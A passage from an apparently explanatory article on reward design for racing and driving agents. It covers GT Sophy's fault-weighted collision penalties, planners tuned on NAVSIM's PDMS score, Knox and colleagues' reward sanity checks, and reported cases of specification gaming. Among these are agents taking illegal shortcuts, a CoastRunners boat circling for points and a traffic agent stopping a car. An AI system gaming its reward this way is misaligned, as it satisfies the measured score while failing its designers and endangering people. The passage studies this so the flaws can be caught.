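where c, r and u are weights, and each bracket is 1 if that kind of contact is happening and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every car that the agent is touching and that is ahead of it on the track. The agent's velocity is v, and the other car's is vᵢ.

The middle term is the rear-end penalty. It grows with the square of the difference in velocity, so the penalty for running into a car 10 m/s slower is 25 times as large as for one 2 m/s slower. The agent can therefore follow closely without risking much from a light tap, but has a strong reason not to hit anyone hard. The penalty applies whatever the cause of the collision, even if the driver ahead brakes unexpectedly early. This is much like the legal presumption that the rear driver is at fault, but with no possibility of rebuttal.

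The engineers used the unsporting penalty only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, where cars exceed 300 km/h. It applies when the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides with one in a curve. Wurman and colleagues exempt collisions in curves where an opponent ran into the agent from behind, an exception that Sony AI's shorter account omits.

| Collision at Sarthe | Any-contact penalty | Rear-end penalty | Unsporting penalty |
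|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into the back of a car on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent sideswipes a car slightly behind it on a straight | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car ahead brakes early in a curve and the agent hits it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another car hits the agent from behind in a curve | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows why the combination is harder to exploit. The two selective terms still rely on a crude judgment of fault, which can be wrong, but the agent now receives some penalty for a collision even when the mistake is in its favour.

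The any-contact penalty discourages contact but does not rule it out. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward weights for a later agent that drives from camera images. Regardless of fault, this agent loses a fixed 6 points for contact, plus half the squared speed difference. It earns 3 points for each metre it gains on an opponent. Suppose it shoves a car at a relative speed of 2 m/s, and both penalties apply at every step of contact. A tenth of a second of contact then loses it 8 points, so the shove increases its total reward if it gains 10 metres, worth 30 points, that it could not have gained cleanly. Half a second of contact loses it 40 points, which is more than the same 10 metres would earn.

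Raising the fixed penalty would remove that incentive, but Wurman and colleagues found that at Sarthe a larger penalty for any contact made the agent very timid. They added the unsporting penalty to avoid this. According to Sony AI, the small penalty did not bring back the timidity of the first tests because the agents had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents.

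The best evidence for the any-contact penalty is a later experiment on the version of GT Sophy that raced in October 2021. Wurman and colleagues trained some agents without that penalty and others without any collision penalties. Each agent ran ten seven-lap races at Sarthe, in teams of four, against copies of the October version. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough guide to what stewards might punish. The agents were notably more aggressive with fewer penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike.

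The agents that lost only the any-contact penalty kept the rear-end and unsporting penalties, so they come closest to testing selective penalties alone. But their total penalty was also smaller. A third group with larger selective penalties and no any-contact penalty would have shown whether the agents were exploiting gaps in the selective penalties or simply responding to a smaller total penalty.

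### The races of 2021

The engineers trained a new batch of agents in the last week and picked the best. At the July event, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best players on three tracks. The agents incurred two collision infractions and one warning, and the humans incurred one infraction. These figures show that the new agents behaved much better than the earlier ones that testers had expected officials to disqualify. They don't show that the agents drove worse than the humans, because three infractions can't be split more evenly than two to one.

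The humans won by 86 points to 70. The MIT Technology Review article *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* calls penalties a key reason for the defeat, and quotes the human driver Takuma Miyazono as saying that GT Sophy's aggressive cornering sometimes pushed them off the track. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes the loss to other weaknesses. One car spun after switching between two neural networks in the middle of a turn. The agents also drove too slowly when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, and one braked as Tomoaki Yamanaka passed it on the final lap.

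The same generation of agents was therefore too aggressive in some situations and too timid in others, so changing the penalty size alone could not have fixed both problems. Sony AI traced the braking partly to training against opponents that could not catch up once they were behind, which gave the agents little experience of being passed. The engineers added faster, well-behaved opponents and a test that rejected agents for braking needlessly in this situation.

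GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 points to 52. Miyazono said that it now left just enough room for a car alongside it in a corner. But it still received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, compared with one penalty and two warnings for the humans. It also had two infractions in total in July, so speed and better racing skills probably mattered more than avoiding penalties, which the magazine suggested made all the difference.

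The October agents behaved well partly because of their reward and partly because people helped select them after training. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, which the engineers filtered by lap time and collisions before a committee reviewed videos and test results. Polyphony Digital's drivers then raced against the finalists and gave their opinions. This let people judge sportsmanship, which no formula had captured during training. At Sarthe, where cars bunch together at the start, GT Sophy used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one afterwards.

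### How training opponents changed the agent

The opponents an agent trains against affect how dangerous it is to drive near another car, and so how the agent responds to a given collision penalty. Sony AI's engineers tested this by training 15 agents from scratch, five for each of three groups of opponents. They then raced these agents at Sarthe, four against four, against the October version of GT Sophy. The finishing places were worth 39 points in total, so 19.5 was a tie.

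The agents that trained with a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best, both in points and in avoiding unsporting collisions. GT Sophy had trained with the same mixture in October. The engineers used each agent's final policy instead of picking its best policy by hand, so human selection does not explain the result.

Agents that trained only against the built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions. Sony AI explains that those drivers were not varied enough to prepare the agents for other opponents. Racing only against copies of itself would not have prepared GT Sophy well either. Wurman and colleagues point out that a human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has only followed its own copies will hit that car from behind.

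The remaining five agents trained against earlier agents that tended to cause accidents. They learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. Sony AI compares this to learned helplessness, a term from psychology for giving up after repeated harm one can't control. The go-or-wait threshold gives a simpler explanation, because the agents were penalized for every collision and these opponents made collisions more likely.

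This result supports the main argument for adding fault to a reward, but it does not show that a fault rule would have helped, because nobody trained a group of agents among aggressive opponents with a fault-weighted penalty. Agents trained that way would also have had many chances to discover which collisions the rule excused. Changing the opponents made agents less timid without the risk that they would learn to exploit such a rule.

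### Rewards written by language models

Sony AI has since made GT Sophy a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7, and GT Sophy's reward still includes a judgment of fault. The baseline reward in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* has a constant penalty for any contact, plus a penalty for an agent at fault that is proportional to the squared difference between the two cars' velocities.

The study, published in 2025, tested whether language models could write a competitive reward from one instruction: win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs, and a filter kept five for training. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the resulting agents using driving data and video and picked the best. One of the researchers then watched that agent and wrote comments for the next round. The study compared this system with two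 simpler ones, running each ten times:

| How each round worked | Runs with a valid final agent | Runs that placed higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five rewards trained; model picks the best; person comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward trained; person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five rewards trained; model picks the best and comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between ten valid agents and eight could easily be due to chance, but the difference between ten and three probably is not. Without a person's comments, the system tended to produce agents that spent too long touching other cars or off the track. The researchers had added the limit on time off the track after seeing agents gain an advantage from illegal shortcuts, another case of specification gaming, which a test that measured only collisions would not have detected.

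An agent counted as valid if it stayed within limits on contact time and time off the track. The researchers set each limit at the worst result from five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy passed by definition. Contact time does not measure fault, because an agent accumulates it when another car hits it from behind, and ramming a rival for a tenth of a second adds very little. The ten valid agents therefore show that a language model can write a reward that limits contact, but not that it can write a fault rule without loopholes.

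The researchers also took a reward that had produced a poor agent and adjusted its weights until its scores on recorded driving agreed almost perfectly with those of a good reward. In one of two such tests, the retrained agent finished higher but collided more than they expected from the good reward. As with a fault classifier, agreement on recorded driving did not guarantee that an agent trained on the new scores would behave the same way.

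Disagreement between people may also limit this approach. When ten people who knew the game compared the overall driving of pairs of agents, they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74.1% of the time. They were not judging blame for particular collisions, but if people disagree as often about blame, labelling more collisions would not give a fault classifier a single standard to learn.

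### Racing etiquette and road law

Racing rules give drivers different duties from those on a public road. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) simplifies the rules for overtaking. An attacking driver gains the right of way by getting close enough to the car ahead with enough space to one side. The driver in front must then leave room on that side, but the attacker is still responsible for avoiding a collision. On a public road, drivers cannot gain priority by closing in on the car ahead, and accidental contact that a steward would ignore may lead to an insurance claim.

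The game also lacks many of the situations where fault matters most on the road. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American (*AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo*, 2022) that the game has no cyclists, pedestrians, breakdowns or objects falling off trucks. A fault rule that works for racing cars might fail badly when one party is on foot.

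GT Sophy also had more reason to seek out contact than most road agents do, because it could gain points by slowing a rival down. A road agent usually has no passing bonus and gains nothing from another driver's delay, though it still gains from keeping up its own speed.

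## At-fault scores as training targets

Sony's engineers wrote their fault rules for training. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans, included a fault test to grade finished software, but other researchers have since used its score as a training reward. Planners tuned on that reward score higher, but several drive worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Most of the documented problems involve parts of the score other than the fault test.

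### From grade to reward

Older benchmarks mostly measured how far a plan strayed from the path of the human driver in the recording. This penalised safe alternatives, and on one popular dataset a model that ignored the camera images could do well by continuing the car's past motion. *NAVSIM* replaced the distance with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). The name comes from a rule-based planner that already used the formula to choose among its own candidate plans, so the formula was a target before it was a grade:

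PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC and DAC are the gates for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area. The other three terms work as follows:

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| EP | Progress along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | Whether the car always stays a minimum time away from a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
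| C | Whether acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits | 0 or 1 |

Suppose an agent can pull out of a side road now, which gives it an EP of 0.8, or wait for a larger gap, which gives it 0.4. It stays on the road and drives smoothly either way.

| What happens | Calculation | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls out without contact | (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.917 |
| Pulls out and hits a car, at fault | 0 × … | 0 |
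| Pulls out; a car hits it from behind; TTC stays at 1 | (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.917 |
| Pulls out; a car hits it from behind; TTC falls to 0 | (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 0.5 |
| Waits | (2 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 0.75 |

If the TTC term stays at 1, being hit from behind scores higher than waiting. This is the go-or-wait example with L at zero, because the agent receives one score for one four-second plan and has no later reward to lose.

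*ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses PDMS as the whole reward. *AdaThinkDrive* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds it to three other rewards, one of which gives a full point for ending within two metres of where the human driver ended. A plan with an at-fault collision loses its PDMS but keeps its points from the other rewards, so NC no longer gates the total. *FPD-Drive* (2026) does not use reinforcement learning. Its planner learns to predict the five PDMS terms for each of 64 candidate plans and picks the plan with the best predicted score. A larger version scored 0.955, slightly above the recorded human drivers' 0.946 on the same test.

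### Tuning a planner that began by imitation

A planner trained by imitation learning copies recorded human driving. If some drivers in similar scenes passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it may learn the average and drive into the obstacle. Li and colleagues therefore trained ReCogDrive by imitation first and then tuned it with a form of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

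1. The planner draws several different plans for the same scene.
2. NAVSIM simulates each plan and returns its PDMS.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each plan's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes plans with a positive result more likely and plans with a negative result less likely. An added imitation term keeps the planner from drifting too far.

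If seven of eight plans score 0.9 and the eighth scores 0 for an at-fault collision, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. If all eight score the same, the planner learns nothing from the scene. Gates make such ties more common because every plan that fails a gate scores zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training directly on gated scores can be unstable.

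Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive's PDMS from 0.868 to 0.896. Average drivable-area compliance (DAC) rose from 0.951 to 0.978 and ego progress (EP) from 0.811 to 0.835. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions (NC) went from 0.983 to 0.982, so the fault gate contributed nothing to the gain. It could not have contributed much, because removing every remaining at-fault collision would have added less than 0.02 to PDMS.

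All of this training takes place among replayed cars, which do not react to the planner. They never open a gap to let it merge, as real drivers might. The fault test also does not count it against the planner when a replayed car hits it from behind, so the reward contains almost no information about how the planner's driving affects the people behind it.

In *S²Planner*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) caution that PDMS does not establish how a planner performs in interactive traffic. NAVSIM's designers showed that PDMS agrees with closed-loop tests better than the older distance measures do. In that comparison, they did not test whether the agreement holds once planners train on PDMS.

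### "When the Score Becomes the Target"

Zhu, Qu and colleagues examined that question in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (September 2026). They compared the versions of published planners from before and after optimisation, without retraining any. They scored both versions on NAVSIM's test scenes and also measured aspects of driving that PDMS omits or barely reflects.

Zhu and colleagues first looked for driving errors that the PDMS formula misses. NAVSIM computes whether a car drives in the correct direction, but gives the result no weight in PDMS. They built 42 pairs of plans with the same speeds, one following the route and the other shifted sideways into oncoming lanes. Both plans in each pair passed the fault and road gates, with identical TTC and comfort scores and nearly equal progress. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 m against the traffic, yet the average difference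 in PDMS was 0.00002. If direction compliance had been a third gate, the wrong-way plans would have scored 0.8 lower.

This missing term could interact with the fault gate. NAVSIM's rule for side contact checks whether the agent's car straddles lanes but doesn't check the lane's direction. A car driving entirely in an oncoming lane would seem to count as keeping to its lane, so the rule could classify a sideswipe there as not the car's fault.

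Zhu and colleagues then checked whether the neglected behaviour had got worse in real trained planners. The table gives the values before and after reinforcement learning for ReCogDrive-2B (the smaller ReCogDrive model), Qwen-Drive and NoRD.

| Average over test scenes | ReCogDrive-2B | Qwen-Drive | NoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
| Direction compliance | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
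| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians; lower is better) | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

After tuning, ReCogDrive-2B failed lane keeping in roughly six more scenes per hundred. A plan fails lane keeping if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for about two seconds outside a junction. Its heading jitter, which adds up how abruptly the planned path changes direction from one half-second to the next, more than tripled. Qwen-Drive's changes were much smaller, and its drop in direction compliance may be noise.

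PDMS includes a comfort term, but it rarely penalizes a jittery plan. NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car whose controller follows the plan only approximately and smooths out much of the jitter. After tuning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. The comfort limits are also loose, and only 0.14% of plans across all the planners failed them.

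A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the pursuit of PDMS caused the changes, since other details of training may matter. A test without any training makes the link more plausible. TOAD, another planner that Zhu and colleagues examined, searches for better plans while its network stays fixed. When they followed the candidate with the highest predicted PDMS, one round of search raised its actual PDMS by 0.008 and cut its direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. (TOAD's normal settings hold the search back, and the plans it actually chose lost less.)

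NoRD also trained on PDMS, but its direction compliance, lane keeping and jitter all improved. It chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may keep it from producing strange ones. It also started from a much lower score, so it could improve by correcting obvious mistakes. The share of its plans that passed both gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while average progress among the plans that passed hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues offer the fixed set of paths only as a possible explanation, because nobody has trained NoRD without it.

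NAVSIM's second version makes direction compliance a gate and adds lane keeping to the score. Under its full procedure, which also starts the planner from positions the human driver never reached, the gains of Qwen-Drive and both ReCogDrive models fell within the margin of error. NoRD kept a gain of 0.079.

### A gain that reverses

In ordinary NAVSIM scoring, the planner makes one plan. Zhu and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in which it received new camera images and planned again every half second for four seconds. They used 288 scenes drawn from another planner's failures. To turn plans into movement, they tested both NAVSIM's controller with a simple model of how a car steers and playback, which placed the car exactly where the plan put it.

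| Planner | PDMS with controller | PDMS with playback | NC with controller | NC with playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.84 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.93 |

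Reinforcement learning improved ReCogDrive-2B by 0.218 with the controller but made it worse by 0.236 with playback. The effect reversed even more sharply for Qwen-Drive. The number of scenes in which it left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback. NoRD improved with both methods.

Qwen-Drive's failures seem to come from replanning. When Zhu and colleagues kept the tuned planner's first plan for the whole four seconds, changing the execution method moved its score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the tuned planner's plans included slowing down shortly after the next update. At that update, however, the new plan usually set a higher speed than the old one, by an average of 2.2 m/s. In one scene, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road at a junction, whereas the untuned version stopped and then drove on safely.

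Playback is the less realistic method because no real car can follow an arbitrary list of points exactly. The reversal therefore shows that the tuned planners had come to depend on a particular controller, not that they would crash on a road. That dependence matters if an engineer puts the planner into a vehicle with a different controller. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the tests lasted only four seconds and used replayed traffic in unusually hard scenes.

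### What happened to at-fault collisions

The NC columns in the table show the fault gate separately. Tuning changed NC by 0.03 or less with the controller, the method used in training. With playback, at-fault collisions became much more common in the three planners whose scores reversed. In the earlier playback runs, the number of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 15 to 63 out of 286 for ReCogDrive-2B, and from 11 to 72 out of 287 for Qwen-Drive. When the surrounding cars could react, Qwen-Drive's count still rose from 13 to 57.

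The test counted these collisions as the planner's fault, so none of them was excused. A planner that had learned to exploit the exemption would have few at-fault collisions and a growing number of excused ones. The increase in at-fault collisions looks more like a side effect of driving too fast and off course.

Results on nuPlan, the older benchmark with longer drives, are also modest. Reinforcement learning improved the overall score of Plan-R1, a planner whose reward has its own collision gates, in both replayed and reactive traffic. Its score on the at-fault gate went from 0.956 to 0.953 in replayed traffic and from 0.934 to 0.944 in reactive traffic, but neither change was statistically reliable.

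An unchanged NC does not rule out exploitation, though, because excused collisions do not lower the score. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many excused collisions any planner had.

### Hazards that the training scenes lack

A gate affects training only in scenes where some plans fail it. Recorded human driving contains few emergencies, so a planner can reach a high NC without learning to brake for one. Theodoridis and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with ReactBench-AD. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the camera images of real scenes, at a point the planner's car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from an Nvidia dataset.

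For each scene, a model made one plan with the object visible and one without. The researchers scored both plans as if the object were there, using their stricter fault test. A plan counted as safe if it had no at-fault collision and stayed on the drivable area. The difference between the two safety rates measures how much the model gained by seeing the hazard. The table gives this gain in percentage points for the NAVSIM scenes with two seconds of warning, the easiest case:

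| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The four lowest-ranked models, all trained on NAVSIM data, hardly reacted. When they failed to avoid a collision, they reduced their speed at contact by less than 2 km/h on average. Nvidia's two Alpamayo models did better, particularly on Nvidia's own scenes, but even in the best case 62% of plans were unsafe.

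Poor image editing probably doesn't explain these failures. A standard object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects, and the three models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested on real stationary cars mostly failed to stop for those too. The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. For most inserted pedestrians, they wrote that the car should slow or stop, but the planned braking was usually too weak.

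For ReCogDrive and SimWAM, the researchers could compare stages of training. Both models used PDMS as the reward in the last stage. These figures are again for two seconds of warning, but only for cars travelling below 20 km/h:

| Model and stage | PDMS | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language model trained on driving | 0.841 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, after imitation | 0.865 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
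| ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning | 0.908 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, after imitation | 0.903 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 0.919 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

PDMS rose at every stage while the reaction to hazards weakened. Most of ReCogDrive's decline came with the imitation stage, which also replaced the part of the model that produces the plan, and less came with reinforcement learning. The common cause may be training on ordinary scenes, whatever the method. A better fault test would not help much with that, because it has nothing to penalise in a scene without a hazard.

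Theodoridis and colleagues taught the imitation version of ReCogDrive the missing behaviour in just 276 updates, changing only the part that produces the plan. They trained it on edited scenes in which the correct plan was to brake, at up to 8 m/s², and stop a metre short of the object. They mixed in equal numbers of unedited scenes and scenes with the object safely off the path, so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing.

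| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from seeing the hazard, all warning times | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| The same for animals, which were not in the training scenes | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans behind real stationary cars | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| PDMS on ordinary scenes | 0.862 | 0.860 |
| NC on ordinary scenes | 0.981 | 0.987 |

The retrained model is far safer in an emergency, but its PDMS is slightly lower because it makes a little less progress. A developer choosing by PDMS would therefore pick the original model, which drives into pedestrians.

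### Has a planner exploited an exemption?

None of these studies shows a planner learning to exploit an at-fault exemption. The closest evidence comes from a test by Theodoridis and colleagues. Before retraining ReCogDrive, they tested whether reinforcement learning on PDMS could teach it to brake. They sampled 32 plans for each of 300 edited scenes, with 100 scenes for each kind of object, and checked which plans the reward would reinforce.

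In 221 scenes, all 32 plans scored the same, so the planner would have learned nothing from them. In 75 of the other 79 scenes, every plan with an above-average score was unsafe under the stricter rules. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, this sometimes happened because the plan ran into the pedestrian but the simulated car, which follows the plan only loosely, missed. In other cases the car grazed the pedestrian from the side, which NAVSIM's test excuses if the car is keeping to its lane.

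The second reason is a fault exemption that rewards a dangerous plan. It can apply only to the crossing pedestrians, in 50 of the 75 scenes, because the test counts any contact with someone standing still as the agent's fault. The published figures do not separate grazes from misses. The plans came from a planner trained only by imitation, so it had not learned to aim for a graze. The test shows that NAVSIM's reward can favour dangerous plans, but nobody trained a planner on these scenes to see whether grazes became more common.

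NAVSIM's test excuses an agent that backs into a moving car, so training on it might also encourage reversing. In the earlier playback runs, Zhu and colleagues counted plans in which ReCogDrive-2B moved forward and then back by more than half a metre. They found 13 among 2,288 plans before reinforcement learning and 528 after it. The exemption probably did not cause the increase, because such plans appeared in only 31 of 12,146 scenes when the planner acted just once, as it does in training. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether any of the reversing cars hit something behind them.

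A direct test would take little work, because NAVSIM's program already has to identify each excused collision in order to ignore it. A researcher could count these collisions by type before and after reinforcement learning on the same scenes. An increase in collisions with replayed cars, which don't brake for the planner, could also mean that the planner had only become more cautious, so the researcher would need to repeat the count with following cars that brake.

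## Specification gaming elsewhere in driving and robotics

Researchers had found serious flaws in driving rewards well before anyone trained a planner on NAVSIM's score. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten to study in detail, and asked the authors for information that the papers had left out. They then applied eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can run without training an agent:

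| Sanity check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers encouraged a style of driving and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 studied in detail offered a guarantee |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | Driving scores better than staying parked even at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
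| Learnable loophole | Trained agents have a bad habit that raises their score | One mild case |
| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out a result that matters | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same result | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their method |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the rules for ending a drive | 9 of 10 papers |

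Failing any of the top four checks means that the reward has a real flaw. The other four are only warnings.

Shaping adds reward for how the agent drives, in the hope that good results will follow. The papers encouraged agents to keep to the centre of the lane, overtake or steer straight. One penalised every lane change, even one that gives an erratic driver more room. In a racing game, an agent rewarded for staying near the middle of the track failed to take the best path, as its designers pointed out. This is the only learned loophole Knox and colleagues identify. They suspect worse ones are absent because designers kept adjusting their rewards until such behaviour disappeared.

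That kind of tuning can hide problems because the designer fits the reward to one algorithm and probably to shorter training runs than the final run. A fault exemption that looks harmless in a short trial could become a loophole when the final agent trains for longer.

To check how the rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, which the car gains back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1 km route, the crash scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. Arriving safely scores 1,003, so an agent that can drive well still has a reason to, but one that can't also scores more by setting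 off than by staying parked.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Only two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues worked out an indifference point, the chance of arriving safely at which setting off and staying parked score the same on average:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

G is the total reward for a drive. The agent does better to stay parked if its real chance of arriving is below p. This is the go-or-wait calculation applied to a whole trip.

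One of the two rewards trained an agent to cross a junction. The agent lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for crossing.

| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | 20 × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | 10 × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |
| Does not move for 20 seconds, the time limit | 100 × −0.01 | −1 |

Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%. Under this reward, the agent should set off even if it crashes in one crossing out of every six or seven. To compare this with human crash rates, Knox and colleagues converted it to a distance:

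distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + ½) × length of the route

The fraction is the number of safe trips per crash, and the half accounts for the trip that ends midway. On a 20 m route, this gives one crash every 0.11 km.

LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has the more cautious reward. Its crash penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Arriving scores about −31, staying parked until the time limit scores −120, and crashing scores about −2,342. The paper lists −515.71 for the crash, but only the larger loss fits its formula and result. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the car arrives 96.2% of the time, or crashes once every 1.02 km.

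Knox and colleagues compared this with the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. They calculated that rate by multiplying the police-recorded crash rate for the age group by 37, an estimate of how much alcohol at or above the legal limit raises the risk. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would be worthwhile for an agent that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers.

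The figure of 2,000 is very rough. The calculation assumes that LeTS-Drive hits something at its average speed, which is 1.35 m/s, or walking pace. Many such bumps would never reach a police record, and the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s would be over 40 times as large. The result also depends on the score for staying parked. If a car that never sets off scored 0, as Knox and colleagues assumed for a paper on motorway driving, even a perfect drive would score worse than staying at home. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on these details, since a crash in every sixth or seventh crossing is unacceptable by any standard. (One of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, and they don't hold it to real-world safety standards.)

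A fault-weighted penalty makes the problem worse. If the agent in the junction example has half the responsibility, the crash penalty falls to 5 and the acceptable crash risk rises from 16.5% to 30.5%. If the agent has no responsibility, crashing scores −0.1, which is better than waiting. A reward that passes the preference check for at-fault crashes can therefore fail it for excused ones, so a designer should run the check separately for each share of responsibility.

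Matching even the drunk teenagers would require a crash penalty of about 180,000 points at this junction, where crossing safely earns 1 point. Designers have a reason to avoid such large penalties: an agent that has barely started training crashes often, so it may correctly learn that it should not drive yet. It then stays still and never gets the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. They point out that a fixed, lenient penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty small enough to keep a beginner driving is too small for a skilled agent. They did not test either remedy. Gran Turismo Sophy offers some support, since a small contact penalty stopped making its agents timid once they got better at driving near others.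 A designer could also use fault exemptions early in training and remove them before the end.

### Rewards that leave something out

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, 16 of them previously unpublished, of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. Many came from a public call for surprising stories, especially ones that might seem unsafe. The collection can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody submitted projects that went as planned. None of the cases involves a car on a public road, but several involve robots, physical machines or simulated vehicles.

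The best-known example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which OpenAI used the game's score as the reward. The score went up when the boat hit targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues report no fix, though they think a different layout of targets would probably have prevented the behaviour. Counting each target only once would also have removed the incentive to circle.

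A reward for a simulated bicycle had the same flaw in a simpler form. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded their agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If each metre of approach earned 1 point, a circle 30 m across would earn 30 points a lap and bring the bicycle no closer. Subtracting the same amount for each metre in the wrong direction fixes this because a full lap then earns nothing, as with the potentials of Ng, Harada and Russell.

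*Correlated Proxies* describes an example closer to driverless cars, a traffic agent rewarded for average speed instead of short commutes. The agent permanently stopped a car on the slip road. Suppose 21 cars would all travel at 25 m/s if the agent's car merged. If it stops and the other 20 speed up to 30 m/s, the average rises to 28.6 m/s, although one car never arrives. A reward for short commutes would count the stopped car's delay.

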